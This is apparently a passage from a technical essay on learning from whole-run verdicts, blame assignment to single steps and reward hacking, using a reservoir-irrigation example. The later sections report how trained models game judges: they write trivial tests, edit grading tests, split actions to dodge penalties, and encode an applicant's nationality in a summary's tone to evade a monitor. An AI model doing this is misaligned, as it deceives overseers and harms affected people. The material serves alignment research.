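The sixteenth watering also has an advantage of 0, for the same reason, while waiting on that day has an advantage of +29. If the reference policy stops at level 40, waiting has an advantage of 0 and the sixteenth watering has an advantage of −29. Waiting scores 29 points higher in both cases, so either reference policy will train the agent correctly. But an advantage of 0 doesn't mean an action is acceptable, because a bad reference policy makes its own bad actions look normal. Estimating advantages also takes extra work, such as restarting runs from the middle to see how they end.

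### When the total hides the lesson

An agent that learns *online*, by acting and observing the results, must also decide what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that totals are enough here too if some mixture of runs would cover all the policies under consideration reasonably well. The number of runs needed then grows with the cube of the length of a run.

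They also construct a two-step problem in which learning from totals is exponentially harder. The agent has to find a secret direction in a space with *d* dimensions. It guesses a direction, and *x* measures how similar the guess is to the secret one, with 1 for a correct guess and at most *b* for any other. The rewards are:

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[x + 1 + \max(0, x-b)\big] \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\,[1 - x]$$

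The second reward tells the agent how close it was, as in a game of hot and cold, so it can find the secret direction in a number of runs that grows roughly with *d*². In the total, however, the two *x* terms cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\max(0, x-b)$$

Every wrong guess now scores exactly 2/3, however close it was. The agent has to try directions one at a time, and the number of possible directions grows exponentially with *d*. The values used in the proof allow about 640 million directions in 100 dimensions. This is consistent with the positive result, because no mixture of runs can cover so many directions well. With step rewards, the agent doesn't need to cover them, because each guess provides information about the others.

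Exact cancellation for every action except one is contrived, but a norm could produce something similar. A sales agent that exaggerates may please customers at first and disappoint them about as much later. Step scores would show both effects, while the total would barely change.

Chen and colleagues also found a trap that doesn't need many dimensions. Suppose an agent's first step always has the same effect and its second step is a choice between A and B. Two sets of rewards are possible:

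| | First step | Then A | Then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Rival explanation | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that has only tried B has always received 0.39, which fits both rows. If the learner settles on the rival explanation, it concludes that B is better, so it never tries A or discovers its mistake. Fitting rewards first and planning afterwards can therefore fail forever. Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses the rewards and the plan together, favouring explanations under which the agent could do well. The true rewards offer a total of 0.40 through A, so the agent tries A and learns which explanation is correct. With norms, this kind of optimism is risky because the agent may learn that an act is wrong only by committing it.

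### What if the judge only accepts or rejects?

Most of these results assume that the run's score is a sum of step rewards, perhaps with random noise. A judge that only accepts or rejects a run can still satisfy this assumption. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, allow yes-or-no verdicts as long as the chance of acceptance rises in proportion to the sum. This could happen when one person, drawn at random from a group whose members disagree, rates the run.

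They prove that learning a nearly best policy then takes about *H*⁴*C*/ε² runs, where ε is the acceptable loss in total reward and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. They also prove that for some problems the number of runs must grow with *H*⁴. With step rewards, the best known lower limit grows with *H*³, so they estimate that learning from a single verdict multiplies the number of runs needed by *H*.

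In their hard case, one action at each step has an average reward of 0.75 and the other 0.25, and the judge accepts the run with a probability equal to the average reward over all its steps. In a run of 16 steps, switching one action changes the chance of acceptance by only about 3 percentage points. Measuring that difference with a standard error half its size takes about 4,100 runs, or about 410,000 if each run has 160 steps. If the judge instead gave a yes-or-no verdict on the step itself, accepting one action 75% of the time and the other 25%, 12 runs would give the same relative precision.

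A learner can use comparisons between runs instead of scores, and the main dependence on length stays the same. But the bound for comparisons also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible totals. When one run is far better than another, people prefer it almost every time, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

#### When one bad step is enough

Many norms don't add up scores across steps. If a judge accepts a run only when every step is acceptable (the worst-step rule with yes-or-no scores), the number of runs needed for learning can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Ren and Xie prove this with an example that resembles a combination lock. Each step has one right action and one wrong one, and the data come from an agent that chooses at random. Only 1 run in 65,536 gets all sixteen steps right, and a rejection rules out only the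 exact sequence that the agent tried. To get within 1/8 of the best possible success rate, a learner may need more than 16,384 runs for sixteen steps, and about 275 billion for forty. With a verdict on every step, one run would be enough, because whenever the agent chose the wrong action, the learner would know the other was right.

The coverage number *C* in this example is only 2, so Jia and colleagues' coverage condition holds. Their result fails to apply only because the verdict isn't a sum.

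The agent in the example acts at random, but a norm model would usually judge a trained agent, which mostly behaves acceptably. This makes rejections more informative. Whether one disputed action is acceptable affects the verdict only if the other fifteen steps all pass. That happens in one of every 32,768 runs for the random agent, but in 86% of runs for an agent that goes wrong at 1% of its steps, independently. In runs of 500 steps, the second figure falls below 1%, so verdicts on long runs give little information about any single step, even when the agent is careful. A careful agent also seldom takes the disputed action, so the data cover it poorly.

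Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient κ. It compares how much two candidate sets of step rewards differ at individual steps with how much they differ in their scores for recorded runs. If κ is large, very different norms give almost the same verdicts. Other rules can make it large too:

- A judge might stop counting at the first violation. Step scores of 1, 1 and −1 then total 1, the same as ten steps of 0.1, even though only the first run contains a violation.
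- A judge might report only the most extreme step. If every run ends with the same serious violation, the worst-step score is always the same, and no amount of data can reveal the milder violations before it.

Ren and Xie show that learning stays feasible for rules that can be applied one step at a time and that change smoothly with the step rewards, as long as κ and a similar coefficient for planning are small. The learner also has to know the rule. When a norm model is trained on people's overall impressions, it may not be known how those people combined the steps.

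#### Adding history makes coverage worse

Adding the relevant history, such as the water level, to the state can often turn a verdict on the whole trajectory back into a sum over its steps. But a more detailed state is harder to cover with data.

Suppose the recorded agent decided at random each day, for 31 days, whether to water. The new policy waters every other day and stops after fifteen waterings.

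| What the state records | Can step rewards express the limit? | Coverage number *C* |
|---|---|---|
| The day | No | 2 |
| The day and the water level | Yes | About 14 |
| The day and every past action | Yes | About 2.1 billion |

The water level works well because many different histories lead to the same level. But coverage still depends on the policy. If the new policy waters on the first fifteen days and then stops, *C* rises to 65,536 when the state consists of the day and the water level, because the random agent almost never waters fifteen days in a row.

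The last row applies to a language model that reads its whole transcript. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the state contains all the preceding text, their coverage condition becomes the much stricter condition for whole runs. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about the agents that norm models are most likely to judge.

In practice, language models learn from one verdict per run. Yuan and colleagues trained models on maths problems using only whether the final answer was correct. Their method fits the whole run's score with a single equation, and it beat GRPO, which used the same kind of verdict, by an average of 1.3 percentage points on six benchmarks. The worst-case bounds are evidently too pessimistic for such tasks, probably because the models can already solve some of the problems when training starts and apply what they learn from one text to similar ones. But checking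 a maths answer takes a program almost no compute, whereas a person who labels a 500-step run for a norm model has to read it.

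## How can blame be traced back to single steps?

Verdicts on long runs take a lot of resources to produce, so the agent should learn as much as possible from each one. A rejection is more useful with an estimate of which step was at fault. A developer could ask a language model to name that step, or could estimate it from the verdicts alone by comparing many accepted runs with many rejected ones.

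*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) describes a method for tracing blame back to single steps. The developer doesn't have to supply a penalty for each step or the limit at which a run becomes unacceptable. The labels record only whether a violation has occurred.

### How TraCeS divides up a verdict

A neural network reads the run one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what has happened. After each step it estimates *P*ₜ, the chance that no violation has occurred so far. The blame for a step depends on the factor by which the step lowers that chance:

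$$f_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}, \qquad P_T = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_T$$

*P*₀ is 1, and *T* is the number of steps. In an invented four-step run, the third step gets nearly all the blame. The last column is used later to train the agent.

| Step | Chance of no violation so far | Factor | Cost (−log of the factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
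| 3 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The fourth step belongs to a run that is probably unacceptable, but it gets little blame because it hardly changes the estimate.

The network outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each step, and the product of these factors is its estimate for the whole run. Training pushes the product towards 1 for accepted runs and towards 0 for rejected ones. The labels don't specify which factor should be small, but a small factor for a step that is common in accepted runs would make the estimates for those runs too low. Training therefore shifts the blame to steps that appear mainly in rejected runs.

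A label can also cover only the beginning of a run. If the first 20 steps are acceptable and the first 40 are not, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

### Training the agent on the factors

The aim is an agent whose runs are acceptable at least a share *d* of the time. Low and colleagues set *d* to 0.9. Most algorithms for learning under a limit expect costs that add up, so they take the negative logarithm of each factor, which turns the product into a sum:

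$$c_t = -\log f_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le -\log d$$

With *d* at 0.9, the average cost per run can be at most 0.105. The run in the table has a total cost of 0.94, of which 0.89 comes from the third step. A standard algorithm then trains the agent to maximise its reward minus a multiple of these costs. The multiple rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The agent's policy also takes the network's running summary as input, so the agent can treat a sixteenth watering differently from a first.

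The limit on the sum is stricter than the original target. Suppose the network gives nine runs in ten a probability of 1 of being acceptable and the tenth a probability of 0.1. The average probability is 0.91, which meets the target, but the average sum is 0.23, more than twice the limit. If the network's estimates are right, the stricter limit makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

The policy changes during training and produces new kinds of runs, so the network needs new labels. It outputs a range for each cost, and the runs with the most uncertain totals get labelled.

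### Results on simulated robots

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks in which simulated robots had to move quickly or circle an area while keeping within a limit on speed or position. Each step cost 0 or 1, and a run was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. A program with access to these costs produced the labels, but the learner never received the costs or the limit.

TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, with averages from 11.3 to 24.7. A simpler method, designed to learn the limit and a cost for each step directly, stayed within the limit on five. An algorithm that was given the true costs and the limit did so on only seven, because such algorithms tend to swing above and below the limit. That algorithm earned more reward than TraCeS on 11 tasks, by at most about 21%.

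These averages don't show how many individual runs were acceptable, which is what *d* is meant to control. Many runs could be above 25 even with an average of 24.7.

The program also labelled each selected run at checkpoints every 5 or 20 steps, so a full-length run had between 20 and 50 labels. With 5,000 runs labelled only at the end, the average cost stayed within the limit on two of the four tasks tested. It exceeded the limit on the other two, reaching 26.6 on one and 50.8 on the other, a running robot called HalfCheetah.

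Low and colleagues randomly flipped some of the checkpoint labels to imitate careless labelling. They used 1,000 labelled runs for each training run. The table gives the average cost, which should be at most 25.

| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
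| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The paper calls the method robust to moderate noise. The results support this on three of the tasks with up to 10% of labels wrong, but on Hopper the agent exceeded the limit with only 5% wrong. On AntRun the agent stayed close to the limit partly by doing less, and its reward fell from 494 to 310 as the noise rose to 20%.

In the one test with human labels, a person watched HalfCheetah and recorded whether it fell over within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled runs, the TraCeS agent stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 and 10 for two other methods. The gap between 20 and 15 could easily be due to chance. A fall is a single visible event, so the study doesn't test whether people's verdicts on cumulative harms can be divided among single steps.

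### What if the agent can make amends?

TraCeS assumes that once a run is unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again. No factor can exceed 1, so the estimated chance that the run is acceptable can never rise. This assumption holds for a leaked password or for water that nobody replaces.

Other norms allow for repair. Suppose an agent sends a customer a rude email and then apologises, and people who read the whole exchange accept it. The labels after each step would be "unacceptable" and then "acceptable". The estimate would have to rise from near 0 to near 1 to match them, which the factors rule out. If an apology follows every rude email, the best compromise under the training rule is an estimate of 0.5 at both points, even though people find these runs easy to judge.

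Labels given only at the end of a run avoid this conflict. The network can keep its estimate high after the rude email and lower it only if the run ends without an apology, as long as it can detect that the run is ending. The predicted verdicts are then correct, but all the blame falls on the final step, when the agent fails to apologise. This is right for a loan, where the only wrong is failing to repay it, but most people would probably blame the rude email too.

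The assumption also affects what the agent learns. A step's cost is never negative, so an apology can't offset any of the cost of the offence. If apologising takes time away from the task, the agent does better by not apologising. The labels also don't discourage a second rude email, because under the assumption the run stays unacceptable whatever the agent does after the first.

A developer can make the assumption true by asking "Has the agent done anything wrong so far?" instead of "Is this run acceptable?", because once the answer is "yes", it stays "yes". But the labels no longer record that people accept a run in which the agent made amends, and an agent that apologises is judged no better than one that doesn't.

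### Earlier methods

Return redistribution, an older approach, can credit a step for repairing earlier harm because it uses differences instead of factors. It replaces a single reward at the end of a run with rewards for each step that add up to the same total. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict the final total after every step and gave each step the change in that prediction. If an apology raises the prediction from −8 to −2, it earns 6.

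RUDDER also assigns blame earlier than TraCeS, because its network predicts how the run will end, while the TraCeS network estimates what has already happened. Suppose an agent rarely opens a password file, but when it does, it leaks the passwords 30% of the time, and a leak is scored −10. Under RUDDER, opening the file lowers the prediction from about 0 to −3, and the leak lowers it by another 7. TraCeS would put all the blame on the leak, since nothing unacceptable has happened before it.

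Arjona-Medina and colleagues identify two ways such predictions can mislead. First, a late state may contain all the information needed to predict the total, as the final water level does at the reservoir. The network can then predict the total without using the waterings that caused it, a problem they call explaining away. To prevent this, they train the network on the changes between successive steps, so that no single input reveals the total. Second, an error in the prediction creates a false reward for whichever step the agent has just taken. Such errors can slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best, because a final correction keeps each run's total the same. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm led to higher final scores on 29 and lower scores on 23, with the clearest gains on games where rewards come late.

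One cruder way to divide a total is to spread it equally over all the steps, a method mentioned in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023).

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, a method that infers which steps are unsafe from verdicts on segments of a run. The evaluator rejects a segment if any step in it is unsafe. RLSF copies each segment's label to every step in it, then treats a kind of step as unsafe if more than half of its appearances were in rejected segments.

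RLSF can classify harmless routine steps as unsafe. If an agent writes a log entry in every segment and the evaluator rejects 60% of segments, RLSF classifies writing log entries as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that RLSF never classifies an unsafe step as safe if the labels are correct and cover every kind of step, because an unsafe step never appears in an accepted segment. They expect more data and shorter segments to reduce the false blame, but only single-step segments are sure to eliminate it. They used single steps in their driving simulations, partly because an untrained driver was so dangerous that the evaluator would have had to reject every longer segment.

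RLSF also requires the total allowed cost as an input, whereas TraCeS doesn't. RLSF stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks where Low and colleagues could compare the two.

TraCeS builds more directly on *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024). Their network also keeps a summary of the run and splits the logarithm of the run's chance of being safe into one term per step. This lets it learn norms about the recent past, such as a limit on average speed over the last 50 steps. In three of their tasks, an agent did worse when its policy didn't take the summary as input. The main drawback was the amount of data. A script labelled about 400,000 runs per task before safety training began, while TraCeS used about 2,600 to 8,800 runs per task in its main tests, plus an existing dataset for its network's initial training.

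### Which step deserves the blame?

All these methods produce numbers for single steps, but the correct numbers aren't obvious. When sixteen waterings leave the village short of water, there are at least three reasonable ways to divide the blame.

One way to assign blame is to place it on the step that crossed the limit, which is the sixteenth watering. Another is to blame every step without which the harm would not have occurred, which means all sixteen, because leaving out any one prevents the shortage. A third is to divide the blame with the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory. Each step's share is the average harm it causes when the steps are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Only the last watering added causes the shortage, and each is last equally often, so each gets one sixteenth of the blame.

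With seventeen waterings, the second rule has the same problem as a do-no-harm test that leaves out one action at a time: it blames none of them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this by measuring degrees of responsibility. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains the measure with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is fully responsible, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five supporters would have to switch sides before a single vote could decide it, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. In general the degree is

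$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this step. With seventeen waterings, *N* is 1.

| Rule | Sixteen waterings | Seventeen waterings |
|---|---|---|
| Step that crossed the limit | Sixteenth: 1, others: 0 | Sixteenth: 1, others: 0 |
| Steps without which there would be no harm | 1 each | 0 each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
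| Shapley value | 1/16 each | 1/17 each |

For training the irrigation agent, the first rule works best. It assigns the whole harm of 30 to the sixteenth watering, so the agent learns to stop in time. Under equal shares, each watering in the rejected run is assigned 1.875 of the harm, which exceeds its reward of 1. An agent that learned to expect this penalty for every watering would never water the field. The second rule would have the same effect, because it assigns a harm of 30 to each watering.

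A perfectly accurate TraCeS network would also blame only the sixteenth watering, because its estimate would stay at 1 until that watering and then drop to 0. Low and colleagues use the same standard to check the blame in their experiments. On the robot tasks, each of the first 25 steps that count toward the limit adds as much to the total as the 26th, but the blame tends to peak near the step that takes the total over the limit.

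Blaming the crossing step makes less sense as an explanation. Suppose the agent turns on a pump that it can't turn off, and the reservoir's level passes the limit of 40 some hours later, while the agent is writing a report. The crossing step is then writing the report, but the mistake was turning on the pump. Training can still work, because the Q-value of turning on the pump includes the later penalty. A person who wants to know what the agent did wrong needs the second rule, which blames turning on the pump.

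Blame can also depend on what the agent knew. The degree of blame is the responsibility that someone should expect to have, given what they know. Halpern describes ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman is fully responsible for the death and the other nine not at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the irrigation agent had good reason to be 95% sure that the reservoir started with 200 units, its blame for the sixteenth watering would be only 0.05. Halpern adds that in law, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know.

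All these answers depend on how the case is described. Halpern defines causes only relative to a model, so smoking can't count as the cause of someone's lung cancer in a model that has no variable for smoking. Similarly, if a neighbour also draws water and the record leaves this out, every rule in the table will divide the neighbour's share of the blame among the agent's steps.

### What the labels can't settle

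Even if everyone agreed on a rule, the labels might not contain enough information to apply it. Suppose an agent always opens a customer's file and then immediately posts the customer's address on a public page. People reject 60% of these runs, perhaps because some customers had agreed to the posting and the record doesn't show which. The network's factors for the two steps must then multiply to 0.4. They could be 1 and 0.4, 0.4 and 1, or about 0.63 each, and all of these fit the labels equally well, however many more runs of the same kind are collected.

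A label between the two steps would separate them, as would some runs in which the agent opens the file but posts nothing. Low and colleagues similarly argue that having fewer checkpoints makes it harder to tell behaviour that causes the rejection from behaviour that merely accompanies a violation. When they moved the checkpoints from every 20 steps to every 100 on a walking task, the average cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0 and the reward fell by about a sixth.

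Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even a learner that knows the exact total reward of every possible run can't determine the reward for each step. Adding a reward of the difference form leaves every total unchanged if the added values are zero at the start and end.

At the reservoir, one could penalize the agent 2 points for every watering and return all the points when the run ends. This would leave each run's total and the best policy unchanged, but the first watering would now look harmful. The ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is only to train an agent, but it matters a great deal for finding out which step was wrong.

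Judgements about parts of runs contain more information than judgements about whole runs. Skalse and colleagues show that an unlimited number of comparisons between fragments of any length determines the reward for every possible step, provided the raters' mistakes follow a known statistical pattern. This works because a fragment can be as short as a single step.

Accept-or-reject verdicts give less information than exact totals. For example, a cost of 4 per watering with a limit of 60 produces the same verdicts as a cost of 1 with a limit of 15. Low and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity explains why the simpler method, which learns the costs and the limit separately, gave erratic results.

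For these reasons they describe their credits as surrogates useful for controlling an agent, and don't claim to have recovered the true costs. A low factor is evidence that a step tends to occur alongside rejection. To find out whether the step is to blame, someone has to change it and see whether the verdict changes.

That test is easy to run with a norm model, because the model judges descriptions. A developer can delete the posting from the record, leave the opened file in place and ask for a new verdict. The new verdict is only as good as the edited record, so if removing a step would have changed what the agent did next, the developer also has to work out the rest of the run.

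## What does training against each kind of verdict teach an agent?

Training changes the agent, whereas editing a record and asking for a new verdict does not. During training, the agent tries many variations of its behaviour, and the ones that score well become more likely. If the judge overlooks some kind of harm, training can push the agent towards it, even if the agent never intends to cheat. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want.

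### What each kind of verdict rewards

At the reservoir, the agent earns 1 point for every 4 units of water it puts on the field, and it can earn 15 points without harming the village. Suppose the agent can now choose how much to draw at once. A memoryless step judge is given only the size of the current draw. It subtracts 30 points if the draw is above 60 units, since a larger draw would take a full reservoir below the village's limit of 40.

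| What the agent does | Points for watering | Penalty | Total | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw of 60 units | 15 | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| One draw of 64 units | 16 | −30 | −14 | 36 |
| Sixteen draws of 4 units | 16 | 0 | 16 | 36 |
| Twenty-five draws of 4 units | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Training on these verdicts teaches the agent to empty the reservoir in small draws. If *p*(*x*) is the penalty for drawing *x* units, splitting a draw pays whenever

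$$p(x+y) > p(x) + p(y)$$

A penalty proportional to the amount removes this advantage but, like a fixed score for every watering, can't express the limit.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition under which training on step scores leads to the best outcomes. Every action with the highest total of present and future step scores must lead to the best outcome. If a worse action has the highest total, the agent learns the wrong behaviour, and if it ties with the best action, the agent may learn either. With the memoryless judge, a sixteenth small draw scores higher than waiting but leads to a worse outcome.

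A judge of final states creates a different incentive. Suppose it subtracts 30 points if the reservoir is below 40 when the run ends, and the agent can pump 40 units from a neighbour's tank but loses 2 points for doing so. The agent can empty the reservoir by watering 25 times, then refill it to 40 with the neighbour's water. It earns 25 − 2 = 23 points, compared with 15 for stopping before the level falls below 40. Training makes every step of that run more likely, including the theft. Adding the neighbour's tank to the final check would discourage the theft, but the judge would still not detect any shortage that the agent repaired before the end.

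An outcome judge can also miss attempts that fail. *hacktrace* (2026) reports how well cheating detectors worked on coding problems where a model could edit the tests that graded it. A score of 1 means the detector ranked cheating above honest work perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. Detectors trained on whether cheating succeeded scored 0.882 to 0.987 on successful cheating but only 0.133 to 0.650 on attempts. Detectors trained on the behaviour itself scored 0.962 to 0.998 on attempts. An agent trained against a detector that learned only from whether cheating succeeded would get little correction for trying to cheat.

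#### When good deeds offset bad ones

Suppose a trajectory judge adds up points for the whole run, with −30 for a shortage and +4 for each leaking pipe that the agent repairs. It accepts the run if the total is at least 0, and the agent earns nothing from a rejected run. The agent loses half a point for each repair because of the time it takes. Eight repairs add 32 to the judge's total, enough to offset a shortage, so the agent can water 25 times and keep 25 − 4 = 21 points. The agent learns to repair pipes because the judge then accepts a run with a shortage.

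The threshold matters because if the agent received the judge's points directly, it would still lose 30 points for a shortage and get at most ten extra waterings from it, however many pipes it repaired.

Offsetting can also happen between runs. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn to keep a quantity within a limit. Many earlier guarantees for such agents covered only the net excess over the limit, added up across runs. An irrigation agent that alternated between 10 and 20 waterings per run would meet a limit of 15 by that measure, although the village would run short of water every second run.

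Müller and colleagues count only the excess, so the same agent accumulates 5 excess waterings every two runs. They prove that their algorithm keeps the total excess over *K* runs to roughly the square root of *K*, so serious violations occur in a shrinking share of runs. The algorithm needs to start from a policy that is already safe, with some margin.

Even without a threshold, summed scores can reward steps that look good but achieve nothing. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on maths problems using a second model that scored each step of the reasoning. In one example, an answer began with three steps of preliminary thinking, which scored well, followed by six steps of working, some of them wrong. Training on the sum of future scores made the thinking more likely and the faulty working less likely. Models trained this way learned to produce the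 preliminary thinking without solving the problem.

Their alternative is to value each step by the lowest score from that step onwards. In the same example, this made every step less likely, with the largest drop at the first mistake. Training became much more stable, but some reward hacking remained. The researchers also saw models shrink their answers to one step or none. A worst-step rule for norms could have a similar effect, because an agent that does very little gives the judge little to mark down.

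### Random errors and blind spots

All these examples assume a judge that applies its rule perfectly, but a norm model makes mistakes. If the mistakes follow a pattern, an agent can learn to exploit them during training. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful acts in a test. The first misses acts at random, so it has a 90% chance of catching any harmful act. The second always misses the same kinds of act, so it never catches an agent that learns to stick to those.

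*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) supports this distinction. The researchers made artificial judges by randomly flipping some correct labels. In training, artificial judges that were 70% or 90% accurate suppressed cheating at least as well as real judges with the same or higher accuracy. With the 90% judge, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. A norm model's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal.

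What an agent learns from a faulty reward can carry over to other tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. In a separate coding test, one model then cheated on 52% of problems, compared with 0.5% after ordinary coding training, and the other cheated on 13%, compared with 6.4%.

### How MONA trains an agent

Another response is to change how the agent learns from the judge. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step reward hacks, in which one bad action scores well, from multi-step hacks. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that score well only in combination, such as emptying the reservoir and refilling it from the neighbour's tank. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), is designed to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks.

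Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest Q-value, which includes expected future rewards. MONA replaces those future rewards with an overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help or harm what comes later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In practice, the developers cut each recorded run into separate one-step runs, add *r*ᴬ to each step's reward and apply an ordinary training update.

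At the reservoir, an overseer that knows the water level can see that a sixteenth watering will cause a shortage. The agent gets 1 − 30 = −29 for it, and a later refill can't make up for this because later rewards don't count. But if the overseer reads only "water the field for an hour", it will approve every watering, and the agent will still empty the reservoir. MONA stops training from rewarding a harm that the agent sets up in stages, but it doesn't help an overseer notice a harm that builds up from harmless-looking steps.

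Farquhar and colleagues use diagrams of cause and effect to prove a theorem about these incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it lies on a path from the agent's action to a reward that counts. In ordinary training, those paths run through all later states and rewards, but under MONA they stop at the current step. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

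In principle, approval can be as informative as future rewards. If it equals the future reward expected under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future reward an expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the action with the highest Q-value under the expert's policy.

MONA never sums Q-values, but it can still fall short of the best policy if the expert is a poor one. In Jia and colleagues' two-step example, with the reference policy as the expert, the agent would go right and earn 2/3 instead of 1.

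### Three test environments

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged.

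The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Training didn't favor easy tests, since they earned no extra approval and their later benefit didn't count. The model earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had held back. The grader's feedback was the same for both methods.

In the second test, the model summarised loan applications, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided each one from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

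The model with ordinary training scored higher than that, although the monitor hardly ever detected a mention of nationality. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on the application made its decisions much worse. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its decisions.

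The penalty doesn't seem to have caused this concealment. *MONA three month later* reports that its sign was once reversed by accident, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were almost the same. The paper suggests that earlier safety training may have made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, so it found a hidden way to use it.

The third test was a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the released data and found that ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of runs and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Training with MONA also removed the hack from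 an agent that started with it.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. A longer horizon made the hack more common. But when they added errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, so a developer with an inaccurate overseer may have to accept some risk of hacking.

### Approval must not depend on results

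In the loan task, the hack returned when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's guess with a test of what happens next. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision and used the resulting reward as the approval. The hack returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy.

This conflicts with the case for hindsight simulation, in which an evaluator rates advice after seeing a simulated result. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can correct a single misleading answer, but they argue that it brings back the incentive to set up a good-looking result over several steps. *MONA three month later* extends the warning to any highly accurate forecast, such as one from a prediction market. If traders notice the nationality hidden in a summary, they will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer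 will approve the summary without knowing why it works.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange sources of approval on a scale. At the safest end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole run and uses the final reward as the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

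A norm model would be a learned overseer, and there is little evidence on how well learned overseers work with MONA. Heath trained one model to predict the intended behaviour in the grid world and another to predict hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run produced no hacking, but the agent did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that rarely finishes anything has few chances to hack. The agent may have needed more training, since that run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

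### Can an overseer recognise a good step in advance?

The main objection to MONA is that the agent can learn only what the overseer can foresee. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be the right question, but an overseer can't tell without knowing a lot about the design so far.

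The agent chooses proposals based only on approval, so the overseer must both accept the useful proposal and rate it above all the useless ones that resemble it. Suppose only one of 1,000 plausible emails would advance the project, and the overseer wrongly gives 1% of the others the same top rating. About ten useless emails then tie with the useful one, and the agent has about a 1 in 11 chance of sending the useful one.

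Byrnes expects the problem to be worst for steps that gather information and for strategies that people don't understand. The standard example of such a strategy is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an expert overseer would probably have rejected it.

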